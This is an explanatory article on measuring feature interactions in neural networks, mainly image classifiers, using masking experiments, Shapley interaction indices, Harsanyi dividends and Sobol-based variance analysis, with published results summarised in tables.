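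Newer image classifiers are often vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between any two patches, however far apart. Nobody appears to have repeated the grid test on these models. The nearest evidence is in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 tiles, arranged differently to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. If each tile added a fixed amount to each class regardless of its position, both pictures would get the same logits, and the network could not classify both correctly.

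The team counted the pairs in which a network classified both pictures correctly. Each picture had nine possible categories, so guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

| Network | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1% to 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled images | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained without labels | 61% |
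| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images with text | 78% |

The BagNets' low scores rule out one local shortcut, recognising the animal from the patterns that form where tiles meet. The two ViT-B/16 networks have similar ImageNet accuracy but score very differently here, which suggests that training matters at least as much as architecture.

Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention inside DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when patches in a middle layer could exchange information only with others at most two patches away, but barely changed when they could exchange it only with more distant ones. So the network's treatment of a patch depends on distant parts of the picture, and some transformers rely on this to succeed on the anagrams. However, the pictures are artificial, and the score doesn't measure how large the interactions are in ordinary photographs.

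### Pasting objects into a scene

Adding an object to a photograph can also change how a network labels objects some distance away. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some photos and pasted them into others, then ran object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. When they pasted an elephant into a living-room scene, the detector failed to detect a cup and a book at some elephant positions, and at another it changed a label from chair to couch. The detector often missed the elephant too.

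For 29 images, the team slid the pasted object across the scene in steps of five pixels and compared the resulting boxes with those for the original photo. They scored each comparison by the average overlap between matching boxes of the same class, and missing or extra boxes lowered the score. They counted a location as affected if its score fell below a threshold.

| Locations included | Affected, threshold 0.5 | Affected, threshold 0.95 |
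|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the disturbance occurred because the pasted object covered parts of the scene, but some remained when it touched nothing. In a less formal trial, the team uploaded two versions of one scene to Google's image-recognition service, each with a keyboard pasted in a different place. The service read the text on a distant sign as "dog bi" in one version and "La Cop" in the other.

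Rosenfeld and colleagues also looked at a partly visible cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged. When they also blanked the background inside the box, the detector correctly labelled the cat. Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the label to "dog", although the cat's pixels were the same throughout.

An additive network could also produce these changes. Suppose a detector reports a cup when its score exceeds 2, the cup scores 2.1, and an elephant anywhere in the picture lowers the cup score by 0.3. Adding the elephant reduces the score to 1.8, so the detector no longer reports the cup, even if the elephant's contribution is the same in every context. Demonstrating an interaction requires the cup score for all four combinations of cup and elephant present or absent, and comparing labels doesn't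 provide those scores. The experiment is good evidence that distant pixels affect a detection, which is a precondition for interaction.

The team suspected that features from outside an object mix with the object's own, but they also listed other possible causes. Pasting leaves abrupt edges that natural photos lack. Detectors also have a clean-up step that discards boxes overlapping a stronger one, so if the pasted object suppresses one box, another can appear in its place and cause further changes. Unfamiliar pairings, such as an elephant with books, are not the whole explanation, because copies of an object from the same photo had similar effects.

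### Small sets of pixels that suffice

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked nearly all of an image, searching for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network confident. Starting from the full image, their procedure repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers confidence least. For large images, it uses gradients to choose many pixels at a time.

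They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. Each photo has 1,024 pixels, so 5% is about 51 pixels.

| Network | Full images | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | Random 5%, after retraining on such images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 53.7% |

With the chosen pixels, the networks were as accurate as on full images and slightly more confident on average. Four people classified the same sort of images with 19.2% accuracy. On ImageNet photos, the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9.1% of the image to be at least 90% confident. The chosen pixels often lay near the borders, away from the object.

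This result does not show that the other 95% of the pixels are redundant. In an additive network, the procedure would keep the pixels with the largest positive contributions and drop the rest, including those that count against the class. A few dozen strong pixels could then match the full score without any interaction. Confidence is also a probability, so it barely changes once the logit is high.

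A better test would mask the chosen pixels and keep the others. If the network is additive, the logits for a set and its complement must sum to v(all) + v(none). In the redundant bicycle network, the wheel and frame score 3 each, which sums to 6, but v(all) + v(none) is only 4. If the chosen 5% and the remaining 95% each gave nearly the full logit, and the baseline logit were near zero, that would be strong evidence of redundancy.

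Carter and colleagues found that the chosen pixels were specific to one trained network. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, got only 25.8% of them right. A new network trained on such subsets did well on them, which the team took as a sign that the pixels carry real information about the class. Some of that information may lie in which pixels were kept, since the selection was based on the first network's prediction.

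The last two columns of the table show that, given a random 5% of the pixels, the original networks did no better than guessing, while networks trained on such images got about half of them right. The pixels therefore held useful information that the original networks could not use, presumably because they had not been trained on images that were almost entirely blank.

### Interactions caused by the mask

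The main objection to every masking experiment is that a masked photo is unlike anything in the training data, so a change in the output may come from the mask itself rather than from the loss of what it covers.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photos and examined a ResNet-50's predictions. The model classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. Across many images, the predictions drifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, an effect they call missingness bias. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predicted class was largely unrelated to the original one.

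Brendel and Bethge also masked a quarter of the image in their joint condition. In the separate condition they masked one square at a time, so a bias that depends on the amount of masking affects the two conditions differently. Suppose masking each of four squares lowers the score by 1 point because real evidence is lost, and masking all four lowers it by 3 more because the regular pattern of gray squares looks like a puzzle. The joint effect is 7 and the sum of the separate effects is 4, so the parts appear redundant although their contents do not interact. If instead masking any amount of the image lowers the score by an extra 2 points, each square masked alone lowers it by 3, for a sum of 12, while masking all four together lowers it by 6, so the parts appear synergistic.

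Two things partly protect the grid test from the effects of the mask itself. First, it fills each square with the square's own mean colour, which disturbs a photo less than black. Jain and colleagues found that a blurred version of the original content caused less bias than a fixed colour, though some bias remained, and that very large squares caused less bias than small ones. Second, a correlation doesn't change when every image gets the same penalty, so the test ignores uniform mask effects, just as it misses uniform interactions.

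If the penalty varies from image to image, it lowers the correlation. The objection is therefore more serious for the deeper networks, where the mask could have caused some of the extra interactions, than for VGG-16, which showed little interaction.

### Making networks tolerate masks

One remedy is to train the network on masked images. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 on images with half the squares missing, it kept its predictions much longer as they removed more of the image. But the retrained network may have different interactions from the network someone wanted to explain.

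Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so an experimenter can remove part of the image more cleanly by leaving patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer tested this way, without retraining, usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. They also removed people from 21,634 photos of everyday scenes and checked which other objects the networks still detected. The transformer's predictions for those objects changed less than the ResNet-50's. Some of a person's apparent influence on a nearby object therefore depends on the network and on how the experimenter removes the person.

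Painting over patches can bias a transformer's predictions too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a vision transformer that detects a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when black patches cover irrelevant parts of it, even though the tumour is still visible. They found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is masked, so joint masks are again more suspect than single ones.

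Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, the corrected list is Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the intact one. In tests on medical images, text and tables, the correction reduced the bias and often did better than retraining. Simple replacement values, such as the average colour of the dataset, gave inconsistent results.

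The effect of such a correction on a measured interaction depends partly on whether the same W and b apply to every mask. If they do, b cancels in the second difference and the corrected interactions are W times the original ones, so additive logits stay additive. But Sridhar and colleagues got better results with a separate W and b for each masked fraction, and then the correction itself can create or remove an interaction between the separate and joint conditions. The correction is also trained to restore the original prediction, so it might hide some of the real loss of evidence. The studies of missingness bias measured predictions and attribution scores, not interactions before and after the correction.

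### Filling the gap with plausible content

Another reply to the objection is to replace the removed region with plausible content. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) samples many possible replacements given the rest of the image, runs the network on each, and averages the probabilities for the class. The region's relevance is the logarithm of the original probability minus the logarithm of this average.

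For two regions Y and Z, the method computes the relevance of removing each alone and of removing both. The joint effect is the difference:

joint effect = relevance(Y and Z) − relevance(Y) − relevance(Z)

This applies the grid test's comparison to one pair of parts, but fills the masked areas with sampled content instead of a mean colour. The joint effect is the second difference with its sign reversed, so a positive value means the two parts are redundant.

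Their example is the OR rule with both inputs on. They treat its output as a number to predict, so no logarithms are needed. As in Oh's version, replacing either input alone changes nothing, but replacing both lowers the average output from 1 to 0.75. The separate relevances are therefore 0 and the joint effect is 0.25. Earlier writers had used this case to argue against removing inputs one at a time, since that makes both look irrelevant. Including the joint effect resolves this problem by showing that the inputs matter together.

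With realistic filling, some of the measured redundancy comes from how predictable objects are and not from how the network combines their parts. If a bicycle's frame and front wheel are visible, a good filler will usually restore a masked rear wheel, so the network loses nothing. If both wheels are masked, the filler has less context for restoring them.

A related problem is that two fillings drawn together tend to match, and the match can be mistaken for an interaction. Blücher and colleagues therefore draw two complete fillings and combine region Y from one with region Z from the other. This removes the dependence between the two fillings, but it makes the images slightly less natural, so the original objection still applies, though less strongly.

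They trained VGG-16, the network that showed few long-range interactions in the grid test, further to identify bird species, then applied the method to it. In five randomly chosen photos, they took the three image regions with the highest relevance and measured how each interacted with the others. The strongest interactions were mostly between individually important regions, some of which were far apart. Randomly chosen regions usually interacted only weakly.

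This doesn't directly contradict the grid test. The grid was placed without regard to image content, while the bird study looked for strong pairs around the most important regions, and a few strong pairs can have little effect on a total over many squares. The output scales also differed, since a class's log-probability depends on the logits of all the other classes. The bird study didn't settle the objection about masks, because it filled the gaps in the photos with a simple histogram-based method and left the effect of that choice to later work. The team filled gaps with real content from the training set only for the much simpler images of handwritten digits. In those images, the interactions were sparse and mostly linked neighbouring patches or characteristic parts of a digit, such as the top left corner of a 5 and the empty space at its lower right.

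## Measuring pairs of image patches across many contexts

In the bird-species experiment, the researchers replaced two regions and left the rest of the photo visible, so they measured each pair in only one context. But whether two patches reinforce or counteract each other can depend on the context.

Suppose a photo has four patches, showing a wheel, a frame, a saddle and the hood of a pram. The network's "bicycle" logit is 0 unless the wheel and the frame are both visible. It is 2 when only those two are visible and 3 when the saddle is visible too. It is −3 when the hood is visible instead of the saddle, because the hood makes the picture look like a pram. It is 2 when all four are visible. The logit is 0 whenever the wheel or the frame is masked, so the pair's second difference in each context equals the logit with both visible.

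| Other patches visible | Context size | Second difference for wheel and frame | Average at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Saddle | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hood | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Saddle and hood | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, summarises such a table in one number. For each context size m, it takes the average second difference over all contexts of that size, written I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j). It then averages over the sizes, giving each the same weight. With n features, m runs from 0 to n − 2, so

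I(i, j) = ( I⁽⁰⁾(i, j) + I⁽¹⁾(i, j) + … + I⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾(i, j) ) / (n − 1)

For the wheel and the frame, the index is (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 4/3. The index also equals the wheel's Shapley value when the frame is always visible minus its Shapley value when the frame is always masked.

### A dip at middle context sizes

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, used the separate averages to find out how much context image networks need for two patches to interact. They divided each photo into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, which leaves 254 other patches for any pair. There are about 10⁷⁵ contexts in which half of those are visible, so the team had to sample contexts.

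The researchers took 50 correctly classified photos per dataset and 200 pairs of patches per photo. The two patches in a pair were at most two patches apart, because interactions in networks are usually stronger between neighbours. For each pair, they tried 13 context sizes, from none of the other patches to all of them, with 100 random contexts per size. They replaced masked patches with the dataset's average pixel value and used the log-odds of the correct class as the output. On average, resampling the contexts changed the results by less than 5%, and resampling the pairs changed them by less than 10%.

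To measure the strength of interaction at each context size, the team averaged each pair's second differences over the contexts, took the absolute value, and averaged over pairs and photos. They then divided the result by its mean over all context sizes.

In AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, the strength was high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible, and low when about half were. Two small networks trained on tabular data had the same U-shaped curve. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) extended the study in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* and found this curve in every type of network they tried.

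| Input | Networks | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, four ResNets | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Photos | Vision transformers: ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Text | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2, AG News, CoLA |
| 3D point clouds | PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv | ModelNet10, ShapeNet |
| Tables | Networks with five and eight layers | Census incomes, TV commercials |

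The curve shows the relative strengths of interactions, not their shares of the output. The full output equals the blank output, plus each feature's effect on its own, plus every pair's average interaction at each context size m, weighted by (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)). With n = 256 patches, an interaction in an empty context gets 255 times the weight of an equally strong one in a full context. The strong interactions in nearly full contexts therefore make up little of this sum. They matter more for occlusion, which removes patches from an otherwise intact image.

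### The explanation from gradients

Deng and colleagues explained the dip by how networks learn. Training changes a network's weights along a gradient, and the team calculated how much of each change comes from a pair's interaction at each context size. The gradient of the average interaction is the average of the gradients for all contexts of that size. If these gradients point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and they cancel more completely when there are more contexts.

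The team assumed that these gradients average to zero, are independent of one another, and vary equally at every context size. The strength of learning is then proportional to

F(m) = (n − m − 1) / ( n(n − 1) × √C(n − 2, m) )

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts of size m. There is only one context with nothing else visible and one with everything else visible, and the number is largest halfway between.

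Taken literally, the formula predicts a far more extreme curve than the measured one. With 256 patches, about 2 × 10²¹ contexts have 5% of the patches visible, so learning should be about 50 billion times weaker there than with an empty context. To match the measured curves, the team replaced n with a smaller number, reasoning that a network's internal features are highly redundant. The good fit they report therefore depends partly on a number they were free to choose.

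Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) made a similar objection in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*. They noted that with 100 or more features, the formula allows only interactions in the smallest contexts, yet networks do well on tasks such as protein docking that need larger ones. They also used a statistical test to reject the idea that the gradients are normally distributed, but the proof doesn't require that. The proof's requirement of independence is doubtful, because two contexts can share nearly all their patches.

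### Weak interactions or cancelling ones

The dip could mean that patches hardly interact when half the image is visible, or that they interact strongly but in opposite directions in different contexts. In the four-patch example, the wheel and the frame interact most strongly at context size 1, with second differences of 3 and −3. These average to 0, so this measure of strength would show no interaction.

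Such cancelling is most likely at middle context sizes, because the contexts differ most there. Two random contexts differ on roughly 10% of the patches when 5% or 95% are visible, and on half of them when half are visible.

Deng and colleagues' own proof also relies on cancellation. It assumes that the gradient for any single context is as large at middle sizes as at the extremes, so the dip comes entirely from averaging. When they measured the gradients in a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), the spread along the main direction was 0.40 with 5% of patches visible, 0.87 with half visible and 1.55 with 95% visible. They considered these differences negligible compared with the differences in the number of contexts. The figures describe gradients rather than interactions, but they give no sign that single contexts of middle size produce unusually weak learning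 signals.

Wu and colleagues repeated the measurements on an untrained ResNet-50 and found the U-shaped curve, which training then changed only slightly. Difficulty in learning therefore cannot explain the dip in the untrained network. Wu and colleagues attributed it to convolutional filters, which combine only nearby pixels, but averaging over more varied contexts could have the same effect. An MLP-Mixer, which connects every patch to every other, started with a similar curve, but after training its curve was much smoother than the ResNet's.

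A ratio used by Ren, Zhang and colleagues in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) could help settle the matter. It divides the absolute value of a pair's average second difference by the average absolute value of its second differences. The ratio is 1 if the interaction has the same sign in every context and close to 0 if positive and negative values cancel. In the four-patch example it is 1, 0 and 1 for the three context sizes. Ren and colleagues used it to compare ordinary networks with ones trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. Interactions in the resistant networks had more consistent signs, especially in small contexts.

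One could test the dip by averaging the absolute second differences at each size and checking whether the curve still falls in the middle. If it does not, the patches interact just as strongly at middle sizes, and only the direction of the interaction varies. That would be a worse problem for attribution than a weak interaction, because a patch's contribution would depend on which other patches were visible, not just how many. If the dip remained, the masks could still be part of the cause, since a half-masked photo is unlike anything in ordinary training data.

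### Networks with a smaller dip

Training on incomplete images changes how interaction strength varies with the number of visible patches. In masked image modelling, a network learns to reconstruct photos with many patches hidden, often 60% or 70% of them, before it learns to classify. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, compared networks trained this way with networks that started from random weights. The reconstruction task strengthened interactions in a small vision transformer when 5% to 50% of patches were visible, and in a ResNet-50 when 10% to 55% were. They concluded that the method works mainly by teaching interactions at these context sizes. Because these networks have already trained on images with missing patches, part of the change may come from better predictions on masked photos. The network's design may also matter, since *MogaNet*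 (2022) reports stronger interactions at middle context sizes in a new type of convolutional network.

Graph networks, which process sets of connected objects such as the atoms in a molecule, can have the opposite pattern. Wu and colleagues trained two of them to predict properties of small molecules. Interactions between pairs of atoms were strongest in small groups at first, but training shifted them towards middle-sized groups. In one network, the peak was at nine atoms, including the pair, in molecules of 10 to 18 atoms. They suggested that groups of this size correspond to chemically meaningful parts. They removed atoms instead of replacing them with a baseline, which makes a direct comparison with photos harder. Still, the result counts against calling the bottleneck "universal", as the 2025 extension by Deng and colleagues does without citing this result.

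### Training for small or large contexts

Deng and colleagues also trained networks to rely on interactions at chosen context sizes. Their method compares the outputs for two random masks, one of which keeps every patch that the other keeps and some more. If a network is additive and its blank output is 0, its average output with 70% of the patches visible is 7/3 of its average output with 30% visible. Subtracting 7/3 of the second output from the first therefore leaves nothing on average, and any remainder comes from interactions. For visible fractions r₁ and r₂, the remainder is

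v(larger set) − (r₂/r₁) × v(smaller set)

It includes interactions at all context sizes up to r₂, with the greatest weight near r₁. The team encouraged these interactions by training the network to classify images from the remainder alone, and discouraged them by training the network so that the remainder carried no information about the class.

The photo columns in the table give AlexNet's accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of a five-layer network on census data under adversarial attack.

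| Interactions favoured | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Census data, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal training) | 88.5 | 56.0 | 38.2 |
| Small contexts | 87.0 | 58.7 | 42.4 |
| Middle contexts | 86.7 | 53.9 | 15.9 |
| Large contexts | 88.7 | 56.1 | 7.3 |

Networks can evidently learn interactions at middle sizes with only a modest loss of accuracy, so the dip is a tendency of ordinary training rather than a limit on what networks can represent.

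The preferred context size had a larger effect on the gap between test and training loss, and on accuracy with masked photos. In the 2025 extension, Deng and colleagues found that AlexNet's loss on CIFAR-10 was higher on test images than on training images by 0.38 when the network favoured small contexts, 0.58 with normal training and 0.76 when it favoured large ones. They also compared accuracy on photos with scattered patches masked and photos with only the surroundings masked. Networks that favoured large contexts did much better when the centre stayed whole, which suggests that they relied more on the object's overall layout. Networks that favoured small contexts did about equally well on both kinds of photo, or better with scattered patches masked.

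This vulnerability to attack agrees with what Ren and colleagues measured in photos. Attacking an ordinary ResNet-18 reduced the average interaction from 0.01 to −0.059 when 95% of patches were visible, but only slightly when fewer than half were visible. One likely reason is that an attack changes pixels all over the image, so a larger context contains more of the changes.

The extra training also exposes a network to many masked images, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of context size. Some of the differences in the table may come from learning to handle masks. Wu and colleagues objected that this training assumes a picture keeps its class however many pixels are missing.

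### Dividing the output among sets of patches

Averages over pairs do not show whether a third or fourth patch is also involved. The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, does, because it counts only what appears when every feature in a set is present. For a set S it equals

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where T runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself.

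In the four-patch example, only four dividends are not zero.

| Set | Dividend |
|---|---|
| Wheel, frame | 2 |
| Wheel, frame, saddle | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Wheel, frame, hood | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| All four | 2 − 2 − 1 + 5 = 4 |

For any mask, the logit is the sum of the dividends of all fully visible sets. When the wheel, the frame and the hood are visible, for instance, the logit is 2 − 5 = −3. The pair's interaction index is also a sum of dividends, taken over the sets that contain the pair, with each dividend divided by one less than the size of its set. This gives 2 + 1/2 − 5/2 + 4/3 = 4/3, as before.

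*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) includes a proof that the dividends reproduce any network's output for every mask. This is true by construction, because n features give 2ⁿ masks and 2ⁿ dividends to fit them. The dividends would reproduce even random outputs. Whether they are informative depends on how many are large.

In trained networks, most dividends seem to be close to zero. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proposed that a network's output comes from a small number of sets with large dividends. Deng and colleagues checked this on their tabular data, whose inputs have 12 or 10 features and therefore 4,096 or 1,024 subsets. They computed every dividend and found that only a few were large. Experiments in *HarsanyiNet* (2023) had the same result.

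### Ten patches and overfitting

A photo with 256 patches has 2²⁵⁶ subsets, far too many to evaluate. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore chose ten patches at random from each photo and treated only those as features, which leaves 1,024 subsets.

Cheng and colleagues also allowed for OR rules. A dividend describes an AND rule, since it counts only when every feature in its set is visible. Even a simple OR rule over ten patches, which outputs 1 if at least one is visible, has 1,023 dividends of 1 or −1. They split each masked output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimized the total size of the terms. A few large terms can then approximate the outputs for all 1,024 masks. They cite a proof that, if a network responds smoothly enough to masking, the number of large terms grows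 roughly as n^1.5 to n², where n is the number of patches. For ten patches this is about 32 to 100, up to a constant factor.

An additive network would have large terms only for single patches. Cheng and colleagues examined how many features each term involved (its interaction order) while training AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16 on photos and a BERT model on text. While training and test loss stayed about equal, most of the interaction strength was in low-order terms, and it fell steadily as order rose. Once the networks began to overfit, the new interactions were mostly of middle order. The team concluded that low-order interactions tend to carry over to new data, but the middle-order ones added by overfitting do not.

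Pure noise would produce interactions much like those added by overfitting. Middle orders have more terms to add up, since there are 252 ways to choose five patches out of ten but only ten ways to choose one. If all 1,024 masked outputs were independent random numbers, the total size of the dividends would peak at sets of six. This supports the team's interpretation that the late interactions behave like noise, but it also means that a peak at middle orders isn't enough to show that a network has learned patterns of that size.

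These results do not conflict with the dip at middle context sizes, for two reasons. A pair has an interaction order of two no matter how many other patches are visible. Also, Cheng and colleagues added up the sizes of terms, while Deng and colleagues averaged signed effects over contexts.

### From ten patches to a whole image

The patches outside the ten are held fixed, but they still affect the result. Suppose the researchers had chosen the wheel and the frame from the four-patch photo but not the saddle or the hood. The pair's dividend would be 2 if the saddle and hood were both masked, 3 if only the saddle were visible and −3 if only the hood were. An interaction among three or four patches would then look like one between two, and its strength and even its sign would depend on whether the other patches were fixed as visible or masked.

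Ten random patches will also miss most interactions between particular parts of an object. When ten patches are drawn from a grid of 256, any given pair appears about once in 725 draws and any given triple about once in 23,000. A few large terms may therefore describe the outputs for those ten patches very well but leave out most of what determines the network's answer for the whole photo.

The proof of sparsity applies to any number of features if its conditions hold, but there would be more large terms with more features. For 256 patches, the range of n^1.5 to n² gives 4,096 to 65,536 large terms, again up to a constant factor. That is a tiny fraction of the 2²⁵⁶ possible terms, but far more than the 256 scores in a heatmap with one score per patch.

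## How much of a network's output additive effects explain

A network can have thousands of interactions and still be nearly additive if they are all small. To see how much interactions matter in total, researchers find the additive function closest to the network and measure how much of the output's variation it fails to reproduce.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the features of an input vary at random and independently of one another. The output then varies too, and its variance is its average squared distance from its mean. A method called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) divides this variance among sets of features. It writes the network as

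f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average output. The one-feature term fᵢ is the average output for a given value of feature i, minus f₀. The two-feature term fᵢⱼ is the average output for given values of both features, minus f₀ and the two one-feature terms. Terms for larger sets of features follow the same pattern. Because the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances sum to the variance of the output. The sum of f₀ and the one-feature terms is the additive function that approximates the output with the smallest average squared error. The additive share is the fraction of the output's variance that this function explains.

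The table shows this for two features that are each on half the time. AND outputs 1 when both are on, and XOR outputs 1 when exactly one is.

| Features on | AND | Closest additive function | XOR | Closest additive function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under AND, turning one feature on raises the average output from 0 to 0.5, which accounts for a variance of 1/16. The two features together account for 2/16 out of a total variance of 3/16, so additive effects explain two thirds of the variance. Under XOR, the average output is 0.5 whether a given feature is on or off, so the closest additive function is a constant and additive effects explain none of the variance.

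Two thirds is a high figure for AND, since neither feature has any effect without the other. In the synergy network from the bicycle example, with outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 5, additive effects explain 93% of the variance even though the frame triples the wheel's effect. On average the wheel adds 2 and the frame adds 3, so they contribute variances of 2²/4 and 3²/4, while the second difference of 2 contributes only 2²/16. An interaction can therefore matter a great deal for one feature in one picture even when the additive share is high.

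The additive share of an AND rule falls quickly as the rule requires more features to be on together. For k features, the share is k/(2ᵏ − 1), which is 43% for three features and about 1% for ten.

### Sobol indices for photographs

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, express these variances feature by feature. The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance that comes from feature i's own term. The total index adds the shares of every larger set that contains the feature:

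Sᵢ = Var(fᵢ) / Var(f)

Tᵢ = sum of Var(f_u) / Var(f) over all sets u that contain i

Each feature of AND has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. Each feature of XOR has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. A feature's total index minus its first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving that feature. The first-order indices of all the features sum to the additive share.

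Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, turned the total index into an attribution method for image classifiers. They divided each photo into an 11-by-11 grid and darkened each region by a random amount, up to completely black. To estimate a region's total index, they changed the darkness of that region alone, averaged the squared change in output over 32 random masks, and divided by twice the output's variance. This took 3,936 runs of the network per photo.

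In a photo of a lynx, the ear tips had a higher total index than first-order index. Fel and colleagues took this as a sign that the tips matter if an eye is also visible.

A deletion test measured the gap between the indices only indirectly. The test greys out regions from most to least important and tracks the class score. A lower result means the score fell faster, so the network depends on the regions ranked as most important.

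| Network | Random order | Ranked by first-order index | Ranked by total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.235 | 0.170 | 0.121 |
| VGG16 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.109 |
| EfficientNet | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.104 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.107 |

Fel and colleagues concluded that modelling the interactions is critical. The total index did better on all four networks, but the first-order ranking was slightly worse than a random one on two of them, which suggests that something besides the missing interactions hurt it. First-order indices sum to at most 1, so with 121 regions they average less than 0.01. The estimator calculates each one by subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers, and 32 masks is a small sample for that. Some of the gap in the table may therefore be sampling error. The deletion scores also compare rankings, so they don't measure what share of the variance is additive.

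### The mean dimension of a digit classifier

A related measure, the mean dimension, is the average number of features in a term, with each term weighted by its share of the variance. An additive function has a mean dimension of 1, and a function consisting of a single interaction among d features has a mean dimension of d. AND has a mean dimension of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, and XOR has a mean dimension of 2.

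The mean dimension also equals the sum of the total indices. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, used this sum to estimate the mean dimension of a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. Each image has 784 pixels, which form more than 10²³⁶ possible sets, but the sum needs only 784 total indices, one per pixel.

Functional ANOVA requires independent features, so Hoyt and Owen sampled each pixel's value independently. They compared 13 ways of sampling, ten of which took each pixel's value from images of a single digit. They measured the network's ten outputs before and after the softmax, the last step, which converts logits into probabilities.

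| Source of each pixel's value | Mean dimension before softmax | After softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white at random | 1.66 to 1.79 | 8.67 to 18.69, leaving out digit 1 |
| Any shade of grey at random | 1.61 to 1.71 | 5.61 to 9.90, leaving out digit 1 |
| Images of all digits | 1.70 to 1.90 | 3.43 to 8.77 |
| Images of one digit (ten versions) | 1.35 to 1.92 | 2.83 to 36.12 |

For digit 1, the first two methods gave impossible values of 936 and 4,109 after the softmax. The formula divides by the variance of the probability of a 1, and that probability hardly varied on such noisy images.

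Before the softmax, the network's output depended mostly on single pixels and on interactions between two or three pixels. Because the mean dimension was 1.92, interactions among 100 or more pixels can account for at most 1% of the variance. The softmax added most of the higher-order interaction. It exponentiates the logits, which turns sums into products, and products can have a very high mean dimension.

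A low mean dimension does not determine the additive share. A value of 1.92 is consistent with a function that is only 8% additive, if all its interactions are between pairs of pixels, and with one that is 90% additive, if its interactions involve ten pixels at a time.

Sampling pixels independently probably also makes the logits look simpler. If a single ReLU unit sums many small independent inputs and the total is normally distributed around the threshold, its additive share is 73% and its mean dimension is 1.47, close to the values for the whole digit network. Pixels in real images form strokes rather than varying independently, and Hoyt and Owen acknowledged that real images occupy only a tiny part of the space they sampled.

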